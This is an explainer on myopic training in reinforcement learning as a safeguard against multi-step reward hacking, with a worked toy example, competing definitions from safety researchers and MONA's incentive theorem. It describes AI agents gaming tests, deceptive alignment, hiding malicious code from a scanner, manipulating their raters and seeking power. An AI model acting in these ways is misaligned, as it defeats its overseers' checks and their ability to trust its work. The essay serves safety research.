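# Myopia as a safety property in reinforcement learning: what it means, what it costs, and whether it stops multi-step plans to wrongly rewarded states

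## How does an agent learn a long route to a wrongly rewarded state?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error, using a learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high numerical scores. In most RL, an action earns credit for everything that follows it. In myopic training, an action earns credit only for the feedback on that action, or on a small, fixed number of actions after it. Some AI safety researchers favour myopic training because they think it removes an incentive to work through many steps towards a wrongly rewarded state. Critics reply that it makes useful agents much harder to train, and that agents may still learn the same long plans from the judgement of whoever gives the feedback. Both sides start from how ordinary RL, which maximises the total reward over a whole episode, teaches long plans.

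### States, actions and returns

RL researchers call the learner an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the position on a Go board or the conversation and files in front of a coding assistant. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which may be zero or negative) and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to some end point, such as the end of a game, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way. The rewards come from a reward function, which can be a few lines of code, a person's ratings, or a second model that imitates such ratings. The supervisor is the person or system that supplies this feedback.

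What ordinary RL maximises is the return, the sum of the present reward and all later ones in the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent takes now, and rₙ is the last reward of the episode. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of each reward relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away gets about 35% of its full weight. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and at γ = 0 only r₀ counts, which is full myopia. Because outcomes may depend on chance, training aims to maximise the expected return. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a form of myopic training, defines the goal of ordinary RL the same way, as the policy that maximises the present reward plus the expected discounted sum of future rewards.

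Many RL algorithms work with a Q-function. For a given state and action, it gives the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the policy in question is the best one available, then in a setting without chance the Q-values obey a simple rule:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

An agent with the right Q-values doesn't need to look ahead. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, because that value already includes the rewards expected later.

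The hard part is making the value of an action reflect the rewards that come later. In a game of Go, the only reward may arrive after two hundred moves, and the algorithm then has to work out which of those moves deserve credit for the win. This is the credit assignment problem, and solving it automatically is a large part of what makes RL useful, because the supervisor only has to recognise a win and doesn't have to say which moves were good.

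### How a reward goes wrong

Everything above takes the reward function as given, but in practice it stands in for something its designers care about and can't measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective, which nobody observes in full, minus the proxy reward used in training. A gap isn't necessarily harmful. If the proxy scored every outcome 5 points above its true value, the best policy for an episode of fixed length would stay the same. By the survey's definition, the gap becomes a problem when the proxy scores a worse outcome higher than a better one.

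*Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), an explainer in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, describes a well-known case from Google DeepMind. Researchers wanted an agent to stack one block on another, and they tied the reward to the height of a particular part of the block. The agent instead flipped the block over, which raised that part and increased the reward without stacking anything.

Training tends to find such errors even when they are rare, because it searches for high scores and an error in the agent's favour produces one. Where the proxy is a learned model of human ratings, as Wang and colleagues describe, strong optimisation also pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in that model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

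The reward errors that matter most are those that last. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who set out a detailed case against relying on myopic training in 2020, at first called the wrongly rewarded states "manipulative". He reasoned that a supervisor who notices a faulty reward will change it, so if the fault survives, something must be keeping the supervisor from noticing. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, pointed out to him that a reward can go wrong in many ways that involve no manipulation. The block-stacking reward, for example, was just a bad choice of measurement. Ngo granted that his word might mislead and changed it to "incorrectly rewarded states". The newer term covers any state that the feedback scores higher than its designers would if they understood the state, whatever the reason they don't.

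### Hacks of one step and of several

The resulting behaviour is usually called reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a single-step reward hack, the agent takes one undesired action that receives a high reward. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they seem to believe already and the users rate the answer highly. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high return. At least two of the steps are needed together for that return, and none is enough alone. Suppose a coding agent first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write tests that are correct but far too easy, then write sloppy code that passes them. This strategy needs both steps, because sloppy code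 would fail demanding tests, and easy tests gain the agent nothing if it then writes good code.

In this scheme, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. Writing a thousand lines of code in one go can therefore count as a single step, so whether a trick is "multi-step" depends partly on how the designers divide the task.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect than single-step ones, for three reasons. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, so a supervisor has more to check. Early steps can also spoil the evaluation of later ones, as the easy tests do. And a long sequence can end in states unlike anything the supervisor had in mind when writing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues add that a single step with very large effects is hard to judge too.

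Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. Every frontier agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the code. Not all of this gap is necessarily reward hacking. An agent that tries and fails to make its features work together will also show a gap, which may partly explain why weaker models had larger ones. Clearer evidence of reward hacking comes from one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which was really a table of memorised test inputs.

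Other evaluators count cheating directly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is therefore achievable, at least on these scenarios.

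These tests used finished models, so they don't show how the models learned to hack, or how many of the hacks took more than one step. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which the company trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. Anthropic had built the environments for that purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to do the same.

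### A worked example

An example with three states, A, B and C, is enough to show the whole mechanism. A repair agent starts every episode in A and earns 1 for each finished job. The job counter is faulty, and after two particular preparatory steps it counts an empty submission as ten finished jobs. The discount factor is 1.

| State | Action | Reward | True worth | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
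| A | deliver | 1 | 1 | episode ends |
| A | set up | −0.1 | −0.1 | go to B |
| B | deliver | 1 | 1 | episode ends |
| B | set up | −0.1 | −0.1 | go to C |
| C | deliver | 1 | 1 | episode ends |
| C | trigger | 10 | 0 | episode ends |

Five of the six rewards are correct, and the only wrong one is the 10 in C. A supervisor who checked every reward in A and B would find nothing to correct, since setting up wastes a little effort and the reward function penalizes it.

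There are four possible episodes. Delivering at once returns 1, setting up once and then delivering returns 0.9, and setting up twice and then delivering returns 0.8. Setting up twice and then triggering returns −0.1 − 0.1 + 10 = 9.8, but its true worth is −0.2, the lowest of the four. Ordinary RL maximises the return, so it favours this last route. The route also meets the definition of a multi-step hack, because the agent can't trigger without both set-up steps, and those steps only lower the return unless the trigger follows.

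Any reward above 1.2 for the trigger would make the hack the best route, so the faulty reward needn't be nearly as large as 10. The route could also be longer. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the hack would still be better than delivering at once even if it took 89 set-up steps.

An agent in A learns to pick −0.1 over +1 because setting up leads to a larger reward later. We can calculate this starting from C, where the best action is worth 10. Setting up in B is therefore worth −0.1 + 10 = 9.9, which is more than delivering. Setting up in A is then worth −0.1 + 9.9 = 9.8, also more than delivering. Solving the last decision first and working backwards is called dynamic programming, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the planning implicit in an RL-trained agent as an approximate solution to this kind of problem.

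A learning agent doesn't have the table of rewards and has to discover them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate for every state and action, and after each step it replaces the old estimate with the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. (Real versions move only part of the way each time.) Say that all estimates begin at zero and that the agent, while exploring, happens to go through the whole hack three times, without ever having tried to deliver in B or C:

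| Estimate for | After 1st pass | After 2nd pass | After 3rd pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| trigger in C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| set up in B | −0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| set up in A | −0.1 | −0.1 | 9.8 |

Credit for the reward of 10 moves back one state per pass. After the first pass, the agent's estimate for setting up in A reflects only the action's small immediate loss. By the third, the estimate is 9.8. Credit moves back this way because the algorithm adds an estimate of the value still to come where the observed rewards stop, which RL researchers call bootstrapping.

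Policy-gradient methods, which Farquhar and colleagues used to train a language model, can credit every action on the route after a single episode. The algorithm waits for the episode to end, adds up the rewards that came after each action, and makes actions with above-average totals more likely. One run through the hack gives the three actions totals of 9.8, 9.9 and 10. Training also favours the hack from the start. An agent that picks between its two actions at random in every state will complete the full route in one episode out of eight, which is enough to give setting up in A an average return of 3.1, against 1 for delivering.

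The agent never needs to understand the fault or intend anything. It does need to find the route at least once, which limits what it can learn. With ten set-up steps instead of two, an agent choosing at random would complete the hack about once in two thousand episodes. But a language model that has already learned a good deal about tests and graders doesn't choose at random, and it may try a long route early on.

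Farquhar and colleagues published a similar example, a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on all other steps. The episode is meant to end when a camera detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn the reward twice. As in A, B and C, the agent first receives small, correct penalties and later a reward the designers never intended.

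In both cases, the learning algorithm reinforces the early steps only because they receive credit for the later reward.

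## What does it mean for an agent to be myopic?

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 is the most direct way to stop a later reward from reinforcing earlier steps. Training then looks for a policy that in every state s picks

the action a with the highest r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. RL researchers call such a policy greedy. In the repair example, a greedy agent in A compares 1 for delivering with −0.1 for setting up, and it delivers. It would deliver in B as well. In C it would still trigger the fault, because there the reward of 10 comes at once. Full myopia removes the reason to travel from A to C, but an agent that ends up in C for some other reason will still take the faulty reward.

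Ngo's 2020 critique and *MONA* both start from this definition. Ngo and some others call it "a discount rate of 0", which can be confusing because, to an economist, a discount rate of zero means that later rewards keep their full weight. Other researchers use "myopic" in broader or narrower senses, some to describe how designers train an agent and some to describe how the trained agent makes choices.

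### Windows and discounts

Between full myopia and ordinary RL, Farquhar and colleagues define M-step myopia, in which training maximises the expected value of

(the sum of γʲrⱼ from j = 0 to j = M) + approval of action M + 1

The last term is the supervisor's approval of the first action after the window, and it stands in for everything that the window cuts off. This resembles bootstrapping, except that the estimate comes from the supervisor and not from rewards the agent has seen. Since j starts at 0, the window holds M + 1 rewards, and that number is the optimisation horizon. (Setting M to 0 doesn't give back MONA's own one-step objective exactly, because that objective adds the supervisor's approval of the present action.)

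Without the approval term and with γ = 1, a repair agent with a window of three rewards learns the hack, because the window from A includes the trigger and makes the hack worth 9.8. With a window of two rewards, the agent would still set up in B, where the trigger is within the window. From A, however, the window includes only the two setup steps, which bring −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, so the agent delivers in A.

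If someone corrected the reward in C to 0, the agent in B would then deliver, and setting up in A would be worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. So the faulty reward changes what the agent in A expects, even though it lies outside A's window, because it changes what the same agent does in B. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects of this coupling are hard to predict, though they think they are probably more benign than those of optimising for the distant reward directly.

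A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 also makes an agent more short-sighted, but by gradually reducing the weight of later rewards. The hack's discounted return from A is −0.1 − 0.1γ + 10γ², which is higher than the 1 for delivering once γ is above about 0.34. At γ = 0.3 the agent delivers, but if the faulty reward were 100 instead of 10, the hack would return 8.87 and the agent would learn it again. For any γ above 0, a large enough faulty reward makes the hack worth more than delivering. A two-reward window keeps the agent in A from working towards the trigger however large the reward is, and it doesn't discount the rewards inside the window.

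How far ahead the agent looks depends partly on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest natural units such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. They add that a step should be smaller, by a safe margin, than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage within it, and that nobody knows how small that is for strongly superhuman systems.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a more general formula. Let fₙ(i) be the weight an agent gives the i-th reward when making its n-th decision. He uses "absolute myopia" for the case where fₙ(i) is 1 if i = n and 0 otherwise. More broadly, he calls an objective myopic if the weights depend on which decision the agent is making, so that no single function f(i) gives the weights for every decision. The two-reward window is myopic in this sense because the repair agent gives the third reward no weight in its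 first decision and full weight in its second.

Smooth discounting is not myopic on Demski's definition, as long as γ is above 0. The n-th decision weights the i-th reward by γ to the power i − n. Multiplying all of that decision's weights by γⁿ leaves its preferences unchanged and turns the weights into γⁱ, which do not depend on n. An agent with γ = 0.1 is very impatient, but all its decisions aim to maximize the same weighted sum of rewards. Demski concedes that his formula misses some cases. For example, a system rewarded for accurate predictions could choose a self-fulfilling prediction while pursuing only its immediate reward.

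### Episodes, world time and agent time

Episodic myopia is a much weaker condition: the agent cares only about what happens in its current training episode. Suppose each day is a separate episode, and an agent is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. An episodically myopic agent won't give up stamps today to get more tomorrow, but it may still spend the whole morning preparing to collect stamps in the afternoon.

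Ordinary RL usually trains for episodic myopia already, since it adds up rewards only to the end of the episode. The repair agent's hack fits inside one episode, so episodic myopia doesn't exclude it. It does exclude behaviour for the sake of later episodes. For example, an agent might act well during training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursue those goals once training is over. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment.

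Ngo defines myopia differently, in terms of "world time" rather than "agent time". He illustrates the difference with debate, a training method in which AI agents argue with each other in front of a judge. The algorithm updates the agents on the judge's verdict after a series of arguments, so an early argument can earn credit for a win several turns later. This makes the training non-myopic in agent time. But the training doesn't reward the agents for their arguments' later effects on the outside world, so Ngo counts debate as myopic in world time.

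He similarly treats an agent's thinking as part of the action it leads to. If a model writes pages of reasoning before it sends one command, training that scores the reasoning and the command together, without regard to what comes after, is still myopic in his sense.

### Myopia in the trained agent

The definitions so far mostly concern which rewards the training algorithm counts. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, focuses instead on the agent's own goal. It uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent internally tries to maximise, and it calls an agent time-limited myopic if the agent gives no weight to its own later utility. Such an agent never accepts less utility now to get more later. For example, if its goal were to imitate a person, it wouldn't give that person a simple plan just to make the next round of imitation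 easier.

Their test case is a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. They assume that the agent's utility equals its reward. A time-limited agent ought to press, and refraining is their stand-in for deception, because a deceptive agent gives up something in training for a larger gain later. But Xu and Hubinger find several ways in which a time-limited agent might refrain after all:

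- The agent may reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does and so made the same choice. If both press, the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 in its own episode, and if both refrain it gets 0.
- In a variant of the game, pressing costs every agent after time step 1,000 ten points. An agent that doesn't know the time, and puts more than 10% on being past that step, expects pressing to cost it more than it gains.
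- The agent may have a different goal, such as never pressing the button, and pursue it quite myopically.

Xu and Hubinger generalise the third case by observing that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Because of the first case, Hubinger has also listed a stricter definition, which requires that training have γ = 0 and, in the limit, favour agents that don't cooperate with their past selves in this way. Shah thought the second requirement already followed from the first under the usual assumptions of RL, which include a clean separation between the agent and its environment.

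Xu and Hubinger want myopic cognition, but they acknowledge that nobody has defined it precisely. Ngo describes it as not making decisions directly on the basis of their long-term consequences, and he also finds the idea poorly specified. Myopic cognition is easy to confuse with myopic training. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued with Ngo for several rounds before realising that he had meant myopic cognition and Ngo had meant myopic training. Several of the people quoted here doubt that myopic training tends to produce myopic cognition.

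Hubinger proposes that an agent thinks myopically if its goal is a function of its output across a Cartesian boundary. This boundary is an imagined line between an agent and the rest of the world, like the one between a player and a video game, where only button presses go in and only pictures come out. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four things a goal can concern: actions and observations, which cross the boundary, the states of the environment, which lie outside it, and the agent's internal states, which lie inside it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about the environment, while one that wants to live in a perfect virtual reality cares about its observations. The paper's "twitch-bot" just wants to twitch, so it cares only about its actions.

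Hubinger wants goals of that last kind because he thinks that a goal about the world turns too easily into full long-term agency, and that an agent with a goal about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. A time limit doesn't remove the first danger. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that an agent with a short-term goal about the world would still take over the world if it could do so fast enough.

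Demski objected that any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs if one scores each output by its likely results. "Take the action with the highest Q-value" refers only to a state and an action, yet it would lead the repair agent straight to the trigger. Hubinger agreed, and answered that the goal must depend on the output by some path that doesn't run through the output's consequences. "Deliver, whatever the state" would meet this condition. The condition rules out many goals, but it leaves open how anyone would recognise a goal that meets it inside a neural network. Hubinger thinks a limit of one step would be easier to verify than a limit of one episode, because an inspector would only have to find out whether the agent plans over several steps at all, not where its plans stop.

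### Where the score comes from

A fully myopic algorithm passes no credit back, so a useful score for an action has to include some estimate of its later effects from the start. Ngo writes the reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and M, which has nothing to do with the M of M-step myopia, is the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. The next state drops out because the estimate has to reach many steps ahead anyway, and seeing one of them adds little.

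This is why Ngo counts imitation learning as myopic. In imitation learning, M(s, a) measures how closely the agent's action matches what the supervisor would have done in the same state, and nothing that happens later can change that score.

Hubinger has at times used "myopic" more narrowly, for training in which no human looks at the model's output to score it. He had in mind a proposal called imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the model, and training moves the model's answers closer to the person's. A distance formula compares the two, so an answer gets no credit for impressing a judge. If the person instead read and rated the model's answers, γ could still be 0, but the training would not be myopic in this narrower sense.

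An agent can also be myopic in Hubinger's sense but not in Shah's. Some imitation algorithms, for example, learn from recordings of an expert but optimise over many steps. Hubinger would call them myopic because they never ask the expert for a judgement. Shah objected that most deep RL agents would also meet this condition, because their rewards come from a program with no human looking. The repair agent would meet it too, since its faulty counter is entirely automatic. Hubinger largely accepted the point, and it seems decisive against using this condition on its own.

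Process supervision, in which the supervisor scores each step of the work and not just the final result, does not by itself make an agent myopic. The repair agent already receives a separate reward for every step, and ordinary RL still teaches it the hack because the algorithm credits the first step with the whole sum of 9.8.

The coding agent that writes its own tests shows the same thing. Suppose correct tests earn 1 whether they are demanding or easy, and the agent's code then earns 0.6 against demanding tests and 1 against easy ones. If the algorithm sums over the episode, writing demanding tests gets credit of 1.6 and writing easy tests gets 2, so the agent learns to write easy ones. If the algorithm counts only the score for the tests, both get 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with their myopic method in this way, giving both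 identical step scores and changing only the horizon.

In MONA, the approval used to score a step also shouldn't depend on direct observation of what the action led to. This excludes several popular ways of scoring steps automatically, such as letting a model finish the task from a given step and checking the result.

Semi-myopia, Ngo's term, keeps the myopic algorithm but drops that restriction. The supervisor waits until the trajectory is over and then scores each action separately. For example, the repair agent might take two setup actions and then the trigger action, after which the counter shows ten finished jobs. A supervisor who believes the counter gives all three actions high scores. The algorithm reinforces each action only by its own score, as γ = 0 requires, and the agent still learns the hack.

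| Sense of "myopic" | Describes | What it leaves out of account | What the repair agent does from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | training | all rewards after the present one | delivers |
| M-step window | training | rewards beyond the first M + 1 | hacks if the window holds three rewards |
| Episodic | training or agent | everything after the episode | hacks |
| Semi-myopic | training | later scores, though the supervisor has seen the outcome | hacks if the supervisor trusts the counter |
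| No human looks at the output | training | a person's reaction to the output | hacks if the counter sets the reward and γ is 1 |
| Time-limited | agent | the agent's own later utility | delivers, if its utility equals its reward |
| Goal over outputs | agent | the consequences of the output | depends on which actions the goal favours |

### Which definition matters?

Ngo and Shah disagreed about semi-myopia. Shah had suggested that a myopic supervisor could collect a full trajectory, look at the consequences and then approve or disapprove each action. Ngo replied that this counts as myopic if the core of myopia is that the agent doesn't do its own credit assignment, but not if the core is that an action's score doesn't depend on its actual effects. Ngo thought Shah's reasons committed him to the second reading, because Shah valued myopia for removing the incentive to steer towards wrongly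 rewarded states, and a supervisor who scores actions by their outcome can restore that incentive.

Shah answered that a fair comparison gives both kinds of training the same information. If designers would wait until the end of a trajectory to set rewards in ordinary RL, they would also wait until then to give approval. Waiting would not require new algorithms, because most deep RL algorithms don't use the rewards until the trajectory is finished. Ngo came to think that he had confused the two readings, and he edited his critique to separate them.

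*MONA*, by Farquhar, Shah and colleagues, later required both conditions, a short horizon and approval that doesn't draw on outcomes. It explains why with an extreme case. If the supervisor played out the whole trajectory in the real environment and then did the same calculations as ordinary RL, the result would be equivalent to ordinary RL. So if "myopic" is meant to mark a difference in safety, taking credit assignment away from the agent can't be enough by itself.

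Demski drew a similar lesson from the exchange between Ngo and Shah. A designer can always make training look myopic by having a far-sighted system supply the scores that a γ = 0 learner follows, so we can't learn much from superficial features such as whether the algorithm adds up several rewards. He proposed basing the definition on its purpose instead. Shah's main claim for myopic training was that small errors in approval are unlikely to encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in a reward function can. Demski argued that a useful definition should therefore pick out the kinds of training in which a small error in the feedback is unlikely to cause a large error in the outcome.

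In the repair example, one of the six rewards is wrong. A γ = 0 agent that learns directly from these rewards delivers in A, and the wrong reward does no harm in any episode that starts there. Another γ = 0 agent might learn from Q-values that someone has calculated from the same rewards. Setting up has the highest Q-value in both A and B, so this agent continues to the trigger. Both agents are fully myopic by the formula, but only the first passes Demski's test.

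His example was a model that imitates a person who answers hard questions by consulting copies of the same setup, which may consult further copies. He would call the training safe enough if the feedback contained independent errors on separate questions, but no better than ordinary RL if a wrong conclusion about human values deep in the chain could spread upwards into many other answers. He said he didn't know how to turn this into a definition.

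Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes an error small. Ngo had already argued, against Shah, that the number of affected states is a poor measure, because one can change it at will by describing the problem differently. Three entries in the second repair agent's score table are wrong, but all three come from a single mistake in the process that produced the table.

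## Why would myopia make an agent safer, and is approval only reward in another form?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case for scoring actions by approval in December 2014, before the debate about myopia, in an essay also published as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed agent would instead pick whatever best serves its goal, so in chess it would play the moves most likely to win. An approval-directed Arthur would play the moves that Hugh would think best.

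Arthur considers only the rating of its current action, so any foresight in its behaviour has to come from Hugh. Christiano wants Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. Hugh's approval is therefore a judgement about consequences, which gives some support to the objection that approval is only reward in another form.

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has also approved of actions that hide the problem. Christiano considers an agent with a slightly wrong goal more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. Someone writing down a goal for a very powerful agent would also have to judge the whole future of the world,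 which Hugh doesn't need to do.

Some rating errors do harm within a single step. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives on. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary stop. If Hugh rates a fatal crossing −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, so Arthur stops.

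### Small errors in rewards and in approval

Shah relies on a similar idea when he claims that small errors in approval are less likely than small errors in rewards to create an incentive for catastrophe. He uses "incentive" to mean only what the feedback favours. An agent might still learn bad goals in training for other reasons.

Shah's example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to steer in circles, collecting points, instead of racing as its designers wanted. He argues that a person scoring each action would not have approved of going in circles, so the agent would not have learned it. He grants that a person handing out rewards would probably have prevented it too. The example therefore shows the advantage of a human judge over an automatic score more clearly than that of approval over reward. Shah answers that people are better at giving approval than rewards, because they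 aren't used to thinking in terms of rewards.

He also points to convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Shah thinks most simple reward functions favour these subgoals, but approval almost never does unless the supervisor believes they are right.

The repair agent from the earlier sections shows how an error in approval can stay local. Suppose that a supervisor scores every action by its true prospects, assuming good decisions afterwards:

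| State | Approval of delivering | Approval of the other action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 (set up) |
| B | 1 | 0.9 (set up) |
| C | 1 | 0 (trigger) |

If the supervisor mistakenly gives the trigger 10, a myopic agent in A still compares 1 with 0.9 and delivers. To lead it from A to the trigger, the supervisor would have to overrate three actions. If each mistake had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would occur in one case in a thousand. Under ordinary RL, the one wrong reward in C is enough to lead the agent from A to the trigger.

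Turner made the same point more generally. He argued that an agent that maximises approval would follow a dangerous plan only if many more or less independent approval judgements fit together into one. He compared an agent that maximises a reward for "Turner has a fun day" with one that maximises his approval of each action, based on whether he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world, because any formula for a fun day would be imperfect, but he wasn't convinced that the second would.

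Ngo argued that the judgements are not independent, because the supervisor scores every action by asking the same question about where it will lead. A supervisor who trusts the repair agent's faulty counter will overrate all three actions, and the chance of the full hack goes back up to 10%. Two of the three errors can also be small, because setting up only has to gain a little more than 0.1 to beat delivering. The small-errors argument therefore depends on the supervisor's mistakes being independent, and an error about how the world works tends to affect many judgements.

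Ngo gave the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves of actions based on how many berries they should produce, the agent will learn to gain resources and power, because these do lead to more berries. Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo responded that a reward function can penalise unauthorised power just as well, if the supervisor is equally able to notice it. Turner thought this was probably the crux of his disagreement with Ngo.

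Farquhar and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on the supervisor noticing the agent's plan. They imagine an agent told to make money with a computer that decides to email ransomware. A scanner checks all outgoing code and catches it. If the designers use the scanner's verdict in training, ordinary RL may teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code, because the supervisor sees no reason it would help with the task. This holds even if the supervisor has never thought of compression as a way to evade the scanner.

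Approval and outcome rewards differ in what the supervisor has to know. A supervisor who rewards outcomes must recognise a trick to penalise it, but under approval the trick fails unless the supervisor sees a reason to approve it. This advantage disappears if the agent can give a plausible reason for the trick, for example that compressed files are quicker to send.

### Which paths does myopia remove?

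MONA turns this reasoning into a theorem about incentives. Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner for a podcast, describes the method as myopically optimising actions according to whether a human thinks they are generally good. An action's score is its immediate reward plus the supervisor's approval.

The theorem uses causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to study what an objective gives an agent reason to influence. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility (whatever it maximises) and nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node.

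Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks, so the diagram contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks

The system may therefore gain by changing what the user thinks. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could choose posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but those changes would no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a special case of MONA in which approval completely replaces the environment's reward.

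Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one node, X, separately from how it affects everything else. Everitt and colleagues say the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if that choice would make a difference to its expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive, meaning that one exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram, if and only if it contains a path from the decision through X to a utility node. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee it.

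MONA's Theorem 3.1 applies this test to a single action in a longer episode:

| What the action may affect | Control incentive in ordinary RL? | Control incentive in MONA? |
|---|---|---|
| The state it produces | yes | yes |
| Its immediate reward | yes | yes |
| The supervisor's approval of it | no such term | yes |
| Later states | yes | no |
| Later rewards | yes | no |

The "yes" entries are slightly too strong, because the path test shows only that these incentives are possible. The safety argument depends on the "no" entries, which the test establishes for any system that matches the diagram.

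In ordinary RL, the repair agent's first decision lies on the path

set up in A → state B → state C → reward of 10

An agent has a reason to control each state along a path because the path ends in its utility. When MONA trains the decision in A, that decision's utility excludes the reward of 10, so the path through C no longer leads to anything the agent maximises. Setting up still leads to B, and then to C if the agent sets up again. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out such side effects, so a myopic agent may still change the distant future a good deal, and the theorem shows only that it gains nothing from doing so.

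The remaining paths run from the decision to its immediate reward and to its approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its present approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. They say designers can let the agent explain each action before the supervisor scores it, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. However, the agent has no reason to use one step to prepare for inflated approval at a later step. In Demski's version, the berry-collecting agent gets no approval for building things that would help it fool its judge later, whereas ordinary RL could assign a high value to building them.

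The danger from the remaining incentive depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. A reader of Christiano's essay objected that if Arthur tested every possible option on a simulated Hugh, it would find a sequence of actions that brainwashed him into approving. That danger arises only if Arthur searches over whole sequences and asks Hugh to rate each one as a whole. A search over single actions is more limited, but it isn't harmless either. One participant in the debate about Ngo's critique thought a perfect search might find actions that amount to taking over the world, at least if approval has no upper limit. He expected more realistic agents to manipulate only the supervisor and the immediate surroundings. Turner also thought maximising approval might lead to short-term manipulation but not to a long-term pursuit of power.

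The result also depends on the diagram having the right arrows. Under semi-myopia, it needs an arrow from later states to the approval node. This creates a path from the agent's decision through those states to its utility, so the agent may again have an incentive to control them.

### Can every approval function be written as a reward function?

Ngo objects that approval and reward can express the same incentives. A supervisor can turn any reward function into approval by giving the agent that function's Q-values, as in the earlier example of the γ = 0 repair agent. The agent then behaves as well, or as badly, as an ordinary RL agent that has learned the reward function perfectly.

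The conversion also works in the other direction, and for any approval function. Ngo takes the rule for Q-values, puts the approval function M in place of Q and solves for the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here max M(s′, a′) is the highest approval for any action a′ in the next state s′, or 0 if the episode has ended. By construction, M is the optimal Q-function of this reward. Every myopic training setup therefore has an ordinary counterpart with the same best policy.

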